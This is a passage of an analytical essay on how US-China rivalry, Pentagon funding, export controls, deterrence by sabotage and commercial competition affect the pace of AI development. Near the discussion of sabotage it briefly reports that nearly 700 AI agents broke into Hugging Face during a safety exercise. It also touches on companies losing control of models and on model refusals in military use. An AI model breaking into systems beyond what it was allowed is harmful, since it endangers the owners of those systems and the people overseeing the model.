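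The administration has asked for much more money for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, the request includes $58.5 billion for AI and for a command system linking the armed services. Of this, $46 billion would pay for government-owned AI infrastructure over several years. DefenseScoop reports a plan to spend $29.5 billion in fiscal 2027 on supercomputers and secure data centres.

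A further $53.6 billion would go to drones, but most of that would not buy frontier AI. Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026) divides this into $16.9 billion for drones and other unmanned systems, $14.4 billion for defences against them, $13.5 billion for supplying forces under attack, and smaller amounts for staff, institutions and systems that work together autonomously. In a separate programme, the Army plans to spend $1 billion on about 340,000 small drones, roughly $2,900 each. Drones that cheap cannot carry the hardware needed to run a frontier model.

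Congress has been less eager than the administration. The $46 billion and the drone money both depend on a special $350 billion package, but the House has proposed only $60 billion, largely for munitions and the cost of current conflicts, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026). Senate appropriators want to put $6.2 billion into drones and counter-drone defences through the ordinary budget, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*.

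The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists China first among the adversaries that justify the bill. The committee calls its recommendation the largest annual investment of its kind in American history, adjusted for inflation. It calculates that this would equal 3.22 per cent of national income, well below the Cold War average. If the share of income spent on defence is a fair measure of how much pressure a country feels from military competition, the United States feels less now than in 1960, when it spent about 9 per cent.

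The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, has made it harder for the US military to pay for AI. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) explains that commands mostly buy AI software from the same accounts that cover training and maintenance, and that the war drained those accounts. In June the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency funds, including $21 billion to replace munitions but no dedicated sum for the AI software that Trump's directives called for. Lackey's company sells such software, so he has an interest in making this complaint, but the figures support his argument. Dafoe's theory concerns the long run, and over a few months a war can favour weapons that a country already knows how to use.

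### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its model, Claude, but Anthropic objected to two, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, negotiations broke down and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a risk to the military supply chain. He issued the formal decision on 3 March 2026. The government could then bar its contractors from using Anthropic's products.

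Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In August a court in California ruled that one designation was invalid and that it unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges asked only whether the decision was reasonable. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The judges accepted that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths, and held that the law did not require hostile intent. Anthropic asked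 the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court not to, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

The dispute looks like a small-scale example of Dafoe's theory. A company tried to limit the military use of its product and lost the customer, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's announcement. Other suppliers have also been warned. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end agreements with companies whose "pattern of conduct" conflicts with the administration's policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026).

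But OpenAI said that its agreement reflected similar limits, which suggests that the Pentagon may have objected to who would enforce the limits as much as to the limits themselves. The designation also deprived the armed forces of one of the best available models. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that the designation could weaken the United States in its competition with China, and pointed out that the Pentagon was still interested in Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cyber capabilities. The designation would have been hard to justify if the government cared only about keeping up with China. The case is good evidence that military demand puts pressure on a company's rules about how its models are used, but much weaker evidence that it makes anyone train models faster.

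### What Beijing has done

China's government announced a plan in 2017 to become the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its main current programme, AI Plus, focuses on spreading the use of AI. Guidelines from August 2025 set targets for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. They cover scientific research, factories, consumer goods, public services and local administration. This approach resembles Ding's advice to the United States to use AI widely.

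The Chinese state also pays for a larger share of its country's AI investment than the American government does. Bank of America estimated in 2025 that China would invest 600 to 700 billion yuan in AI that year, with about 400 billion ($56 billion) coming from government. Some of this spending is military. Researchers at Georgetown University examined more than 2,800 AI-related contracts that the Chinese armed forces awarded in 2023 and 2024. They found that about three-quarters of the organisations that won more than one contract came from outside the traditional state-owned arms industry. In February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's models.

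Rivalry is one of several motives for this spending. China's workforce is shrinking and its growth has slowed, so its leaders would have reason to want productive machines even without competition from the United States. American restrictions on chips have given them another reason to build up their own suppliers.

### How much of the pace can rivalry explain?

Private companies have paid for most of the rise of AI. Bowne (2023) writes in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* that governments funded earlier military technologies to meet their own needs, whereas companies have developed AI mainly for civilian uses. The Pentagon has been slow to adopt it. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) suggests that militaries may continue to find commercial AI hard to use because it depends on plentiful data, repeated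 practice and stable laws, all of which are scarce in war. In the 1980s the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on Reagan's missile defence programme because nobody could test its software under realistic conditions before it had to work.

A rough calculation shows how little military money has mattered so far. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent around $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, much of it on data centres. The Pentagon's four contracts with AI companies could bring in $800 million at most, or 0.2 per cent of that. Suppose, for illustration, that the world's computing power for AI triples every year. A permanent increase of 0.2 per cent would bring any given level forward by

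ln(1.002)/ln 3 ≈ 0.002 years

which is less than a day. If Congress approved the whole $46 billion for government AI infrastructure and the Pentagon spent it in a single year, that would equal about 11.5 per cent of what the four companies invested in 2025. By the same formula, this would bring progress forward by about five weeks. Even that is too high if chips are scarce, because the Pentagon would then be taking them from companies that wanted to train models.

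Saving time matters much more than adding money when growth is this fast, so easing permits is the more plausible way for a government to speed AI up. If easier permits took six months off the construction of every new data centre, the same computing power would arrive six months sooner, though nobody has shown that Trump's order has saved anything like that. A rule that delayed every new model by six months would slow AI by the same amount. In the United States, rivalry probably matters most through the rules that politicians have decided not to make. This effect is also the hardest to measure, because the country regulated the internet lightly and might have done the same with AI even without a rival.

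In China the state's share of investment is large enough that government policy could explain much more of the pace of AI development. But government spending on AI is evidence of rivalry only if the money would not have been spent without the United States as a rival.

### The case that the race is partly a belief

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on the risks of AI, argues that there is little evidence that China's leaders are racing the United States to build AGI. He also argues that talk of a race discourages regulation and cooperation and may start one. In 2018, he and the philosopher Stephen Cave warned that such talk could lead developers to cut corners even if no race existed.

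In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Critics noted that its report gave hardly any evidence that Beijing had a similar programme. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that China's AI should be strongly oriented towards applications, and China's AI Plus targets measure how widely people use AI rather than how capable the best model is. In public, Chinese officials reject the idea of a race. TechRadar reports that a foreign ministry spokesman called American warnings about a Chinese lead "fearmongering", and Xi has described AI development as a symphony of international cooperation, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

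Public statements are weak evidence here, since a country racing in secret would also deny it. In any case, DeepSeek's founder has said that his goal is AGI, and in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive announced that the company was working towards artificial superintelligence. The Politburo called for attention to "general artificial intelligence" in 2023, though the Chinese term can also mean AI with many uses. The evidence fits a government that wants strong models and lets its companies pursue AGI, but has not made AGI a national project. China is competing hard with the United States over AI, though perhaps not in the race to AGI that the commission had in mind.

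People also use the China argument to pursue other goals. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, brought notes to a Senate hearing that suggested he answer any question about breaking up the company by saying that a breakup would strengthen Chinese firms. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the race would effectively be over if Chinese companies could train models on copyrighted work and American companies could not. Nvidia has used China's progress to argue for selling China more chips, and others have used it to argue for selling fewer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a Chinese lead a grave danger and asked the industry to slow down in the same essay. The argument may still be true, but it is a poor guide to which policy rivalry requires because it supports opposite policies equally well.

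A false belief can also come true because people act on it. If enough customers wrongly believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) applies this idea from sociology, known as the self-fulfilling prophecy, to expectations about AI. The paper discusses how societies respond to AI in general, but a race between states could start in the same way. If the United States speeds up AI development because it expects China to race, China then has a good reason to speed up too.

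### The missile gap

Something similar happened after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. Many Americans believed that the Soviets were about to pull far ahead in long-range nuclear missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have hundreds of missiles by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential election.

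The missile gap was in America's favour. The United States recovered its first film from a spy satellite in August 1960, and by September 1961 intelligence analysts had cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had already told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap. Kennedy nevertheless asked Congress in March for money to double the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles, and the United States eventually deployed a thousand of them. In 1967 McNamara admitted that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

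The Soviet Union then built the missile force the Americans had imagined, and by about 1970 it had more land-based missiles than the United States. Its leaders had other reasons, including their humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but they were clearly also responding to a large American arsenal.

The precedent is good evidence that a great power can race against a threat that does not exist, and continue after learning the truth. It fits AI less well because the Soviet Union had almost no missiles and exaggerated its arsenal, while Chinese companies publish capable models that anybody can test. Outsiders can therefore see roughly how good Chinese AI is, though they are less sure what the government wants it for.

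### What would tell real pressure from imagined pressure?

Defenders of Dafoe's theory can reply that, through vicarious selection, expected pressure moves states in the same way as real pressure. A government cannot wait for proof that its rival is racing if the proof would come too late. On this view, it does not matter that the missile gap was false, because Eisenhower and Kennedy had to decide before satellites had photographed enough of the Soviet Union to disprove it.

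If the pressure is real, though, only an agreement or a change in the technology will help. Better intelligence might be enough when the pressure comes from a mistaken belief about the rival, at least until the rival responds to that belief and makes it true.

In the worked game, a player that sees little danger races whatever its rival does. Financial Express reports that Trump has called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. A president who believes that would want to go fast to win the prize, even if he learned that China had no interest in AGI. Critics who hope to slow the United States by correcting its picture of China may therefore fail unless they also persuade its leaders that the technology is dangerous.

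Evidence about where China's advanced chips go, for example, could still separate the two kinds of pressure. If China's government were racing to AGI, it would probably gather these scarce chips in a few very large data centres for training, whereas a government mainly interested in AI Plus would spread them among companies and provinces to run existing models. Satellite photographs and purchase records could show some of this.

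American behaviour also provides evidence. If real pressure from China drives policy, American effort should rise when China gains ground and ease when it falls behind. If good and bad news about China both lead to the same demand for speed, as the news from the satellites did in 1961, then the main cause of that demand is something other than China. Another test is what a government will give up to stay ahead. Congress has hesitated to pay for the AI infrastructure that the Pentagon requested, and the Pentagon has excluded a leading American developer over conditions of use. A country that believed its survival depended on having the best AI within a few years would probably have done neither.

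## Can rivalry between states also slow AI?

A government that fears falling behind in AI can speed up its own developers or slow its rival's. Since 2022, the United States has tried to slow China by restricting chip sales, and some strategists expect governments to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects. Rivalry can also slow a country's own progress, because secrecy hampers research and armed forces need reliable technology. If both sides fear the same disaster, they may agree on limits.

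### Denying China chips

In October 2022 the United States barred companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Nvidia designed slower chips for its Chinese customers, and a year later Washington banned those too. The Trump administration blocked another of Nvidia's slower chips, the H20, in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. That December Trump announced that Chinese companies could buy the more powerful H200, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government.

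In November 2026 the H200 was still the best chip China could buy, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China was trying to build its own, and that China's chips were "probably many years behind". He has an interest in saying that US chip policy works, but the small number of orders still matters, because a government determined to reach AGI first would probably have told its companies to buy every H200 they could get. China's leaders seem to care more about having their own chip industry, though that would also help them in a long race.

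Chinese companies can also rent time on chips in foreign data centres. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented computing could make up a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. Singh also reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy. If DePue is right, the ban has done little to stop the companies it was aimed at from using those chips.

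On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against such renting. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will give a Chinese-owned company more than a certain amount of computing power. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is an American company that files monthly reports.

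The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips of similar speed in about two months, so 750 would have needed about five months. But frontier models take far more computing than V3. The research group Epoch AI estimates very roughly that xAI used about 150 times as much for Grok 4 in 2025. If officials can enforce the rule, it should prevent Chinese companies from renting enough computing power in one place to train a frontier model. They could still serve customers from many small data centres, which does not require the chips to be close together.

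The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China but says it obeys the law. China's progress does not explain the rule's timing. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* reports Bessent's statement that four government agencies had wanted Megaspeed on a trade blacklist but the Commerce Department had not added it. Trump suggested that same week that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

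Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. It forecasts that export controls and the difficulty of making more chips domestically will keep China from narrowing the gap much for two or three years, with less certainty about the longer run. Lower investment also contributes to the gap. In 2025 the four largest American technology companies invested more than four times Bank of America's estimate of all AI investment in China, so many Chinese companies would have had fewer chips even without export controls.

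Export controls also slow China rather than AI as a whole. Factories can make only so many advanced chips, so a chip that Nvidia cannot sell in China probably goes to an American company and speeds up its work. The controls could slow the frontier only indirectly, if a longer lead made American leaders willing to take more care. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. That is a reason to protect the lead, but the United States would still have to decide whether to use any of it to develop AI more cautiously.

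### Threatening sabotage

A government could also threaten to destroy what its rival builds. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that this threat could stop any state from trying to dominate the others with AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt once ran Google. Alexandr Wang ran a company that supplies training data when the paper came out, and now leads AI development at Meta.

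*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, begins with a state that sees a rival close to building superintelligence. The rival might lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and use it to dominate everyone else. Either way, the first state has a reason to stop the project, whether by hacking into a training run and quietly spoiling it or by bombing the data centre. The paper argues that because every state can foresee this, none will dare to make an open bid for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to prevent nuclear war, and they think it already describes the situation of the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see more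 of what happens inside them.

The idea is attractive because it does not depend on trust. In the worked game, a large enough risk of sabotage would cancel the one-point gain from racing alone. But the threat can only work if a state can see its rival's project. Satellites cannot detect a better algorithm that gets much more out of the same chips. A state that cannot tell how far its rival has got may strike too late, or strike a project that posed no danger. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty by calling surveillance of rival projects a "wicked problem", meaning one that is open-ended and has no clear test of success.

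They put the choice of a threshold in the same class. A missile launch is a single event that both sides recognise, whereas AI improves a little with each model. Each model is also a product that hospitals and banks want to buy, so no particular release may ever seem worth a war. A leading state could reach superintelligence in steps each too small to provoke an attack.

Companies do not behave as if rival states were deterring them from building superintelligence. Meta calls its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Alibaba's chief executive has publicly named superintelligence as a goal. If deterrence were already working, they would have good reason to keep that goal quiet. Defenders of the claim that deterrence already holds can answer that nobody is close enough to superintelligence for the threat to apply yet. They may be right, but then no evidence supports their claim, and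 nobody will be able to test it until the race is nearly over.

The most serious difficulty is the risk of escalation. A nuclear power promises to retaliate after an attack, but a state that wants to stop an AI project has to attack first, in peacetime, perhaps on the soil of a country with nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives two precedents from the early nuclear age. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The United States did neither, and the Soviet Union and China both built their arsenals. These cases show that leaders consider preventive attacks, but they are stronger evidence that leaders are reluctant to attack a major power.

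Hacking is a more believable threat because it is less likely to start a war. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran did not go to war over it. But Iran replaced the machines and carried on. AI developers save copies of a model throughout its training, so a developer that discovered an attack could often go back to an earlier copy and lose only days or weeks of work. To hold its rival back for long, a state would have to attack repeatedly or do physical damage, and physical damage would bring back the danger of war.

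AI systems can also carry out attacks that no government ordered. In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If they had broken into a Chinese data centre, Beijing might have mistaken the accident for sabotage. Threats of sabotage could still restrain a government that was clearly about to win the AI race outright, but there is no sign that they have slowed anyone so far.

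### Secrecy and the demand for reliability

Governments that treat a technology as a weapon also slow their own researchers. On the Manhattan Project, General Groves wanted each scientist to know only what he needed for his own job. Many complained that this slowed the work, and Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, persuaded Groves to allow open discussion inside the laboratory.

Similar rules would probably hurt AI companies more, because so much of their progress comes from shared ideas. Epoch AI says discoveries spread when researchers gossip, change employers or work out from public information what a rival must have done. It also notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. A government that required security clearances for frontier research would lose many of them. Hendrycks and colleagues want tighter security, but they also recommend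 easier immigration for AI scientists. They list the conflict between security and productivity among their wicked problems.

For now, American companies keep more from outsiders than from their own staff, so their secrecy slows followers more than it slows the companies themselves. The effect has limits. Epoch AI points out that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, from little public information. Secrecy can also speed up a race if a government cannot see its rival's work and assumes the worst.

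Armed forces have a different reason for going slowly. They can tolerate fewer mistakes than an office can, because a model that misidentifies a target may kill the wrong people. A 2023 Pentagon directive required realistic testing of autonomous weapons and a review by senior officials before the armed forces could use many of them. Such tests can take years, while companies replace their best models every few months. A general may therefore have to choose between an old model that testers understand and a new one that they do not.

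Military demand for reliability slows the use of AI in weapons much more than it slows AI development, because companies train models for other customers without waiting for the army. This demand also does not always favour caution. In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, officials objected to a model that refused some requests. They considered a model reliable if it followed instructions, whereas a safety researcher might consider it more reliable if it sometimes refused.

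### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials discussed the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi went further when they met in Washington in September 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they set up a regular dialogue, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and that it was due to meet by November. They also agreed to open a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (InfoCom, 2026) reports that the White House did not set a date for the channel to start, or define which incidents would count or what information each side would share.

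Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent suggested the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists. Neither government gains from these dangers, so the two can discuss them more easily than limits on their own programmes. By 10 November Bessent also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

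When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a vaguer account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports. Bessent himself first spoke of "any military decisions", but then said that no major military operation should start without a human involved. Under the second version, a commander could order an attack and leave every later decision to machines. Neither Bessent's account nor Xinhua's mentions a way for one country to check on the other.

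Both sides also give up little under the agreement, since generals already want control over their own weapons. It does not limit how fast either country trains AI models. In Shenzhen, Xi also called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, but Trump rejected global regulation the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

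Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told a panel that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that US-China relations allow, VOA reports. He argued that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. A binding limit would therefore require the United States to give up its lead or China to accept second place, which is roughly what the Baruch Plan would have required of Stalin.

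The incident channel could still be useful, partly because it would help a government tell an accident from an attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. From these reports, each government would learn much more about what its companies were doing, which it would need to know for any stricter agreement later.

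The United States announced its new chip rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, and China could carry them out because it controls much of the world's supply of minerals such as gallium and germanium. The two leaders still met. A state can evidently deny a rival technology while negotiating with it, at least when the talks require so little of either side.

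### Would an American slowdown hand China the lead?

If an agreement is out of reach, the United States could still slow its own companies down. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, concluded that the country could slow down a good deal without losing its lead, after examining the usual objection that China would carry on at the same speed and overtake it.

It starts from the present gap between American and Chinese models. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 on Epoch's capabilities index when it came out in December 2025, slightly below the 146.8 that OpenAI's o3 had scored that April.

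Chinese developers have stayed this close partly as fast followers, learning from the leaders' products and discoveries. One method is distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that many developers use it openly, for example to make smaller versions of their own models. American companies object when competitors distill their models without permission. Wildeford and Bearman report in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

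ChinaTalk uses an estimate by IFP of how far behind China would be without distillation. The top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese competitors, even counting the compute the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, IFP calculates that this should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation shortens the lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves it close to the seven months that Epoch observed.

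These figures allow a rough calculation of what a slowdown would cost. Sixteen is two multiplied by itself four times, so the American advantage amounts to four doublings, and each is worth 13/4, or 3.25, months. If *R* is the ratio of American to Chinese compute, then

lead from compute = 3.25 × log₂ *R* months

Halving American compute would reduce *R* to 8 and the lead from compute to 9.75 months. The table shows how much of that lead would remain after distillation if Chinese companies still won back half of it, and if they still won back 6.5 months.

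| American advantage in compute | Lead from compute | Lead if distillation recovers half | Lead if distillation recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times (now) | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 8 times | 9.75 months | 4.9 months | 3.25 months |
| 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.25 months | None |

Halving its compute would therefore shorten the United States' actual lead by between about one and a half and three months. China would draw level only if the United States gave up three-quarters of its compute, and only on the less favourable assumption. By the same formula, if the November export rule cut Chinese companies off from all their rented computing, and that was a quarter of what they had, *R* would rise from 16 to about 21 and the lead from compute would grow by about 1.3 months. Good enforcement could thus offset part of a slowdown, but it could not make up for a large one.

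### What the calculation assumes

The table describes a single cut, after which compute in both countries grows as before. A permanent ceiling would reduce the American lead much more. If American compute stayed at its present level while China's doubled every year, the lead from compute would shrink by 3.25 months a year and disappear after four years, or sooner with distillation. Anyone who proposes a limit on training therefore has to say how long the limit would last and whether it would rise.

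The calculation may also understate how much the first cut would slow progress. At 3.25 months per doubling, a normal year of progress is equivalent to a 13-fold increase in compute. Companies do not acquire chips that fast, so some of that progress must come from better algorithms. The table assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate, but they might not. Epoch AI reports that AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, and with half the compute they could run fewer.

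The estimate for distillation is the least certain. Epoch AI reviewed the evidence in April 2026 and called it patchy. In one experiment, DeepSeek used its R1 model to train smaller models. R1 scored 71.5 per cent on a hard science test, while a model with 32 billion weights scored 62.1 per cent and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 per cent. The smaller models kept much of R1's ability, but less of it as their size fell. Distillation also saved far more compute on a mathematics test than on the science test. Epoch guesses that it reduces the compute a follower needs by several times, but less than tenfold. A fourfold saving would be two doublings, or 6.5 months, which matches IFP's figure. IFP also relied on the R1 experiments, so the match is weaker support than agreement between independent estimates would be.

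Some developers think distillation is overrated. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) writes that distillation mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the big improvements come later from reinforcement learning, when the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check and learns from the results. Beren, whose own company also distils from other models, thinks Chinese developers use the method because it is cheap, and that they could pay Chinese experts to write the data instead. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* takes the middle view that distillation helps enormously with some abilities and much less with others.

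If Beren is right, China would lose less than ChinaTalk expects by having no new American models to learn from. ChinaTalk replies that followers have other advantages. They can wait until a data set costs a tenth of its original price, or copy a technique that someone else has already paid to prove. ChinaTalk suspects that all these advantages together are worth somewhat more than 6.5 months. The scale of the copying suggests that Chinese companies find it useful. In September 2026 Anthropic attributed another 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. But the companies may copy this much because it is cheap, even if they could manage without it.

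*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by scaling01 points out that estimates of the gap usually measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The time the follower will take to reach the leader's present position may be different, and estimating it requires a forecast. If American companies stopped work tomorrow, Chinese companies would not necessarily catch up in seven months. They could take longer, because they would have less compute and no new models to copy. They could also catch up sooner if their government gave them more chips, and Epoch AI sees signs in China's latest Five-Year Plan that the government may want a stronger push towards AGI.

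Epoch also expects AI systems to do more of the research that improves them, which would favour whichever companies could run the most copies. A limit that kept American companies from automating research while Chinese companies automated theirs could set the American companies back far more than the table suggests. Past data on compute and capability cannot show how much, because people did nearly all the research in the period they cover.

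### Limits on training and delays in release

ChinaTalk also considers a rule that would let American companies build models as fast as they liked but require them to test the models for longer before release. It estimates that the companies' best unreleased models are about two months ahead of their public ones and about nine months ahead of Chinese models. If the rule delayed every release by another six months, public American models would be eight months behind the best unreleased ones, and Chinese models would be only one month behind the public ones. But Chinese developers would then have little left to learn from the public American models, so their progress would slow, and the gap between Chinese models and the best unreleased American ones might stay the same or even grow.

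A delay in release could thus protect the American lead better than a limit on training would, because it doesn't slow AI development in America. Companies would still build more capable models and use them internally, so a delay would reduce the risks from misuse by customers but not the risk that a company loses control of a model in its own data centre. Addressing that second risk requires a limit on training, which would reduce the American lead.

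A delay in release would also cost American companies sales, because customers would see Chinese products that looked almost as good, probably at lower prices. ChinaTalk expects the American companies to lose some revenue but doubts that all of it would go to China. Over several years, though, lower sales would leave them less money for training, so the delay would unintentionally limit training too.

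American companies are also trying to stop distillation without delaying the release of their models. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from users. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this and other safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, although it expects attackers to find ways round them. A model that writes software also has to show the user its code and many of its actions, so a competitor can still learn from those. If the safeguards hold, delaying releases would deprive Chinese companies of little more, because they would already have lost most of what they were copying. The American lead would grow towards 13 months, and the United States would have room for a larger cut in training than it has now.

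On these figures, the United States would stay ahead if it delayed releases or halved its compute once, so the claim that any American slowdown would give China the lead is too strong. But the margin for a cut in compute is thin. If the lead from compute were a fifth smaller (10.4 months instead of 13) and distillation won back a fifth more (7.8 months instead of 6.5), halving American compute would let China draw level. The claim is much stronger for a ceiling on American compute that lasts for years while China's compute keeps growing. It is also stronger if the size of the lead matters. A lead of three months instead of six matters little if AI remains a market with several successful companies, but it could matter a great deal if whoever first automates AI research can stay ahead permanently.

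## How does commercial competition act on AI companies?

A company that delays a model can fall behind its rivals even if the United States stays ahead of China, because most of those rivals are American. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. On 7 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the main index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 fifteen days later, and by the end of the month it led both by five points. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google claimed in November that its Gemini 4 Neon ranked first on the same company's index of coding agents.

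### What being ahead is worth

The prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, shows how much money depends on keeping up with competitors. Revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it was $16.29 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that quarter-on-quarter growth then slowed from 145 per cent to 45 per cent. Those figures imply revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter.

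More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Anthropic would not necessarily lose that much revenue if it released nothing for six months, because many customers who switch to each new Claude would otherwise keep paying for the old one. They would leave only if a rival offered something clearly better or cheaper.

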